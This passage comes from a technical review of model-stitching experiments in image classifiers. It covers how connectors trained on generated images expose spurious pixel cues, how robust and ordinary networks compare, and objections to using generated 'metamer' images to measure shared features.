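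This sender passed or failed on agreement probability depending on how the connector was trained. Changing the connector's training inputs exposed the mismatch, whereas replacing accuracy with agreement did not do so by itself, and neither did replacing hard labels with soft labels or direct matching. Accuracy would probably have been enough once the training inputs had changed. If the receiver is right on 93% of test images and the stitched network predicts the same class on only 10%, the stitched network can be right on at most 17%, even if it is right on every image the receiver gets wrong.

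The two procedures also differed in data augmentation, which could have affected the result. Athanasiadis and colleagues turned off random flips and crops when training on generated images, because an altered copy might no longer match the sender's activations. Turning them off for ordinary stitching as well made little difference. Both procedures started from the same least-squares fit on real images, so the connector for the pixel-pattern sender started from a solution that used the false match, and training on generated images moved it away from that solution.

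### Unseen cues

The new procedure also reduced the excessive agreement that connectors get from pixel patterns neither network saw in training. With a sender trained on low-resolution ImageNet pictures, excessive agreement often fell close to zero under all three objectives that use the receiver's responses. This was close to its level in the control, which replaced the patterns with random noise. Excessive agreement also fell for a sender that differed from the receiver only in its random seed, although it was small to begin with.

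A likely reason is that the generated images break the link between the pattern and the receiver's response. They lack any information about the animal that the sender did not keep, so the receiver may no longer respond as it would to that animal. The colour then predicts the target much less well. Hard labels preserve the link, and connectors trained on generated images with hard labels still used the patterns.

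No training objective was best on every architecture. On ViT-Tiny, a small transformer, direct matching removed the use of patterns most effectively. On ResNet-18, VGG-16 and ViT-Base, functional latent alignment did so about as well as direct matching and generally gave higher agreement. Soft labels gave the highest agreement on transformers but removed less of the pattern use. Athanasiadis and colleagues describe a trade-off between finding a useful alignment and avoiding unseen cues.

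### Robust and ordinary networks again

Balogh and Jelasity found that robust and ordinary networks are compatible at every layer when judged by clean accuracy. Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the comparison with two ordinary and two adversarially trained networks, training and testing each connector on either clean images only or attacked images only. Ordinary stitching again gave smooth transitions under direct matching and functional latent alignment, this time for every combination. With soft labels, it broke down when the receiver was ordinary and the connector was trained on attacked images.

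Under the new procedure, robust and ordinary networks differed even on clean images, and pairs of robust networks agreed more than any other combination. Similar results with VGG-16 and ViT-Tiny, and on ImageNet-100, make it less likely that this is specific to one architecture.

Independent evidence supports the finding about robust pairs. The two adversarially trained networks in Nanda and colleagues' table had by far the highest shared-invariance scores. Feather and colleagues found that other networks generally didn't recognise images generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, but more often recognised images generated from adversarially trained networks. They take this as a sign that adversarial training removes invariances specific to one network, because adding such invariances would have made the images harder for other networks to recognise.

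However, the similarity depends on how the networks became robust. Nanda and colleagues compared networks trained by three robust training methods, with similar clean and robust accuracy, and found that most pairs shared only moderate invariance, with scores around 0.5. The stitching experiments used the same kind of adversarial training for both robust networks.

Two robust networks can also share invariances and still give different answers. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* generated images that match a real image's activations just before the output layer, starting from a photograph of another class instead of noise. As robustness increased, networks agreed more often on these images but less often on ordinary ones. The paper traces the disagreement to the output layers. Training new output layers on the robust networks' activations produced predictions that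 agreed more than those of the original networks, but the new layers were less accurate.

That finding matters for stitching because a stitched network uses the receiver's output layer, so a difference between the two networks' output layers can't make the stitched network disagree with the receiver. Two robust networks can therefore stitch together well, even under the new procedure, while the intact networks disagree on many ordinary photographs.

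### Objections to the generated images

The generated images are unlike anything the receiver saw in training. Feather and colleagues found that many images generated from late layers look like noise, and people recognised them at close to chance. A receiver still has to output some class for such an image, but its choice may have little to do with how it processes real images, in which case the connector would be learning from arbitrary targets.

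The identity stitch partly addresses this objection. When sender and receiver are the same network, an image that matches the activations at the cut also matches every later activation, so the targets remain correct however strange the image looks. Unnatural images alone therefore don't cause a low score. The objection still applies to pairs of different networks, where the receiver's response to a strange image might differ for reasons that don't affect real images. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, two ordinary networks that differed only in their random seed assigned the same class to 35% to 52% of generated images. Anyone who considers such networks compatible for practical purposes would find a criterion based on these images too strict at deep layers.

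The result also depends on how the search chooses among the many images that would match. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, compared three searches, checking whether people would see the generated images as similar to the originals. With a plain search, adversarially trained networks looked human-like and standard networks did not. A search that favoured natural-looking images made standard networks look better too, and one that favoured images unlike the original made every network look bad. Nanda and colleagues recommend the plain search for comparing networks, which is the kind Athanasiadis and colleagues used.

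Searching for the worst case has the same effect between networks. Nanda and colleagues also chose images that one network represented alike and the other represented as differently as possible. Every pair of networks then scored below 0.1, including the two adversarially trained networks that had scored over 0.93. Two networks nearly always differ on some inputs, so a useful comparison has to measure how they differ on typical ones. The search method determines which inputs count as typical.

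Other search methods give different results for the same network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer images from single networks are unrecognisable, but finds that optimising one image across several networks can produce natural-looking ones. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) uses a gradient-free search. For the late layers of standard networks, it finds images that are further from the original but that other networks recognise much more often. Repeating the stitching experiment with images from such a search would show whether the low scores depend on noise-like images. Feather and colleagues also warn that their own method, which is similar to the plain search, may not sample evenly from the images that match.

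Even if the receiver's responses are meaningful, a low score may reflect differences that never matter. If colour and stroke always agree in the images a system will encounter, joining a colour network to a stroke network does no harm, and ordinary stitching already measures whether the combination works. The new procedure is closer to a test of whether the networks share features, which matters more if colour and stroke might stop agreeing.

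A high score at an early layer is little evidence of which features the sender goes on to use, because early layers are closer to passing on the whole image unchanged. A sender that did this would have no invariances, so each generated image would be a copy of the original and the new procedure would reduce to ordinary stitching. The test also covers only what the sender ignores. If the sender's activations carry both colour and shape and the receiver uses only shape, the pair can pass even if the sender's own answers depend on colour. Reversing the roles of the two networks checks for this, because the network that uses only shape would then have to pass on the colour.

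Athanasiadis and colleagues assume that training on real images finds a single best connector, and on that assumption they treat any drop in agreement as a violation of the requirement. The failed identity stitch of ViT-Base suggests that the assumption may not hold under soft labels, so part of a drop could come from training reaching a different connector. Comparing each drop with the drop in an identity stitch would help separate this effect from a violation.

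There is no oracle measure of similarity to check the scores against, so the experiment relies on intuitive expectations. Of the four senders, these expectations are well founded for the two at the ends of the ranking, where the right answer is known. The order of the middle two is less certain, because nobody knows whether a self-supervised network shares fewer features with the receiver than one trained from another seed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the procedure can reject a known false match and accept a known true one, but weaker evidence that it ranks intermediate cases correctly.

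All of the stitching tests use image classifiers, but researchers have searched for matching inputs in other kinds of network too. Feather and colleagues also generated sounds for speech-recognition networks, and *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies the idea to networks that process graphs. Text would be harder because gradient descent relies on small changes, which are possible for pixels but not for words. A researcher could instead adjust the vectors that represent the words, but the result might not correspond to any real text, which would make the receiver's response even harder to interpret.
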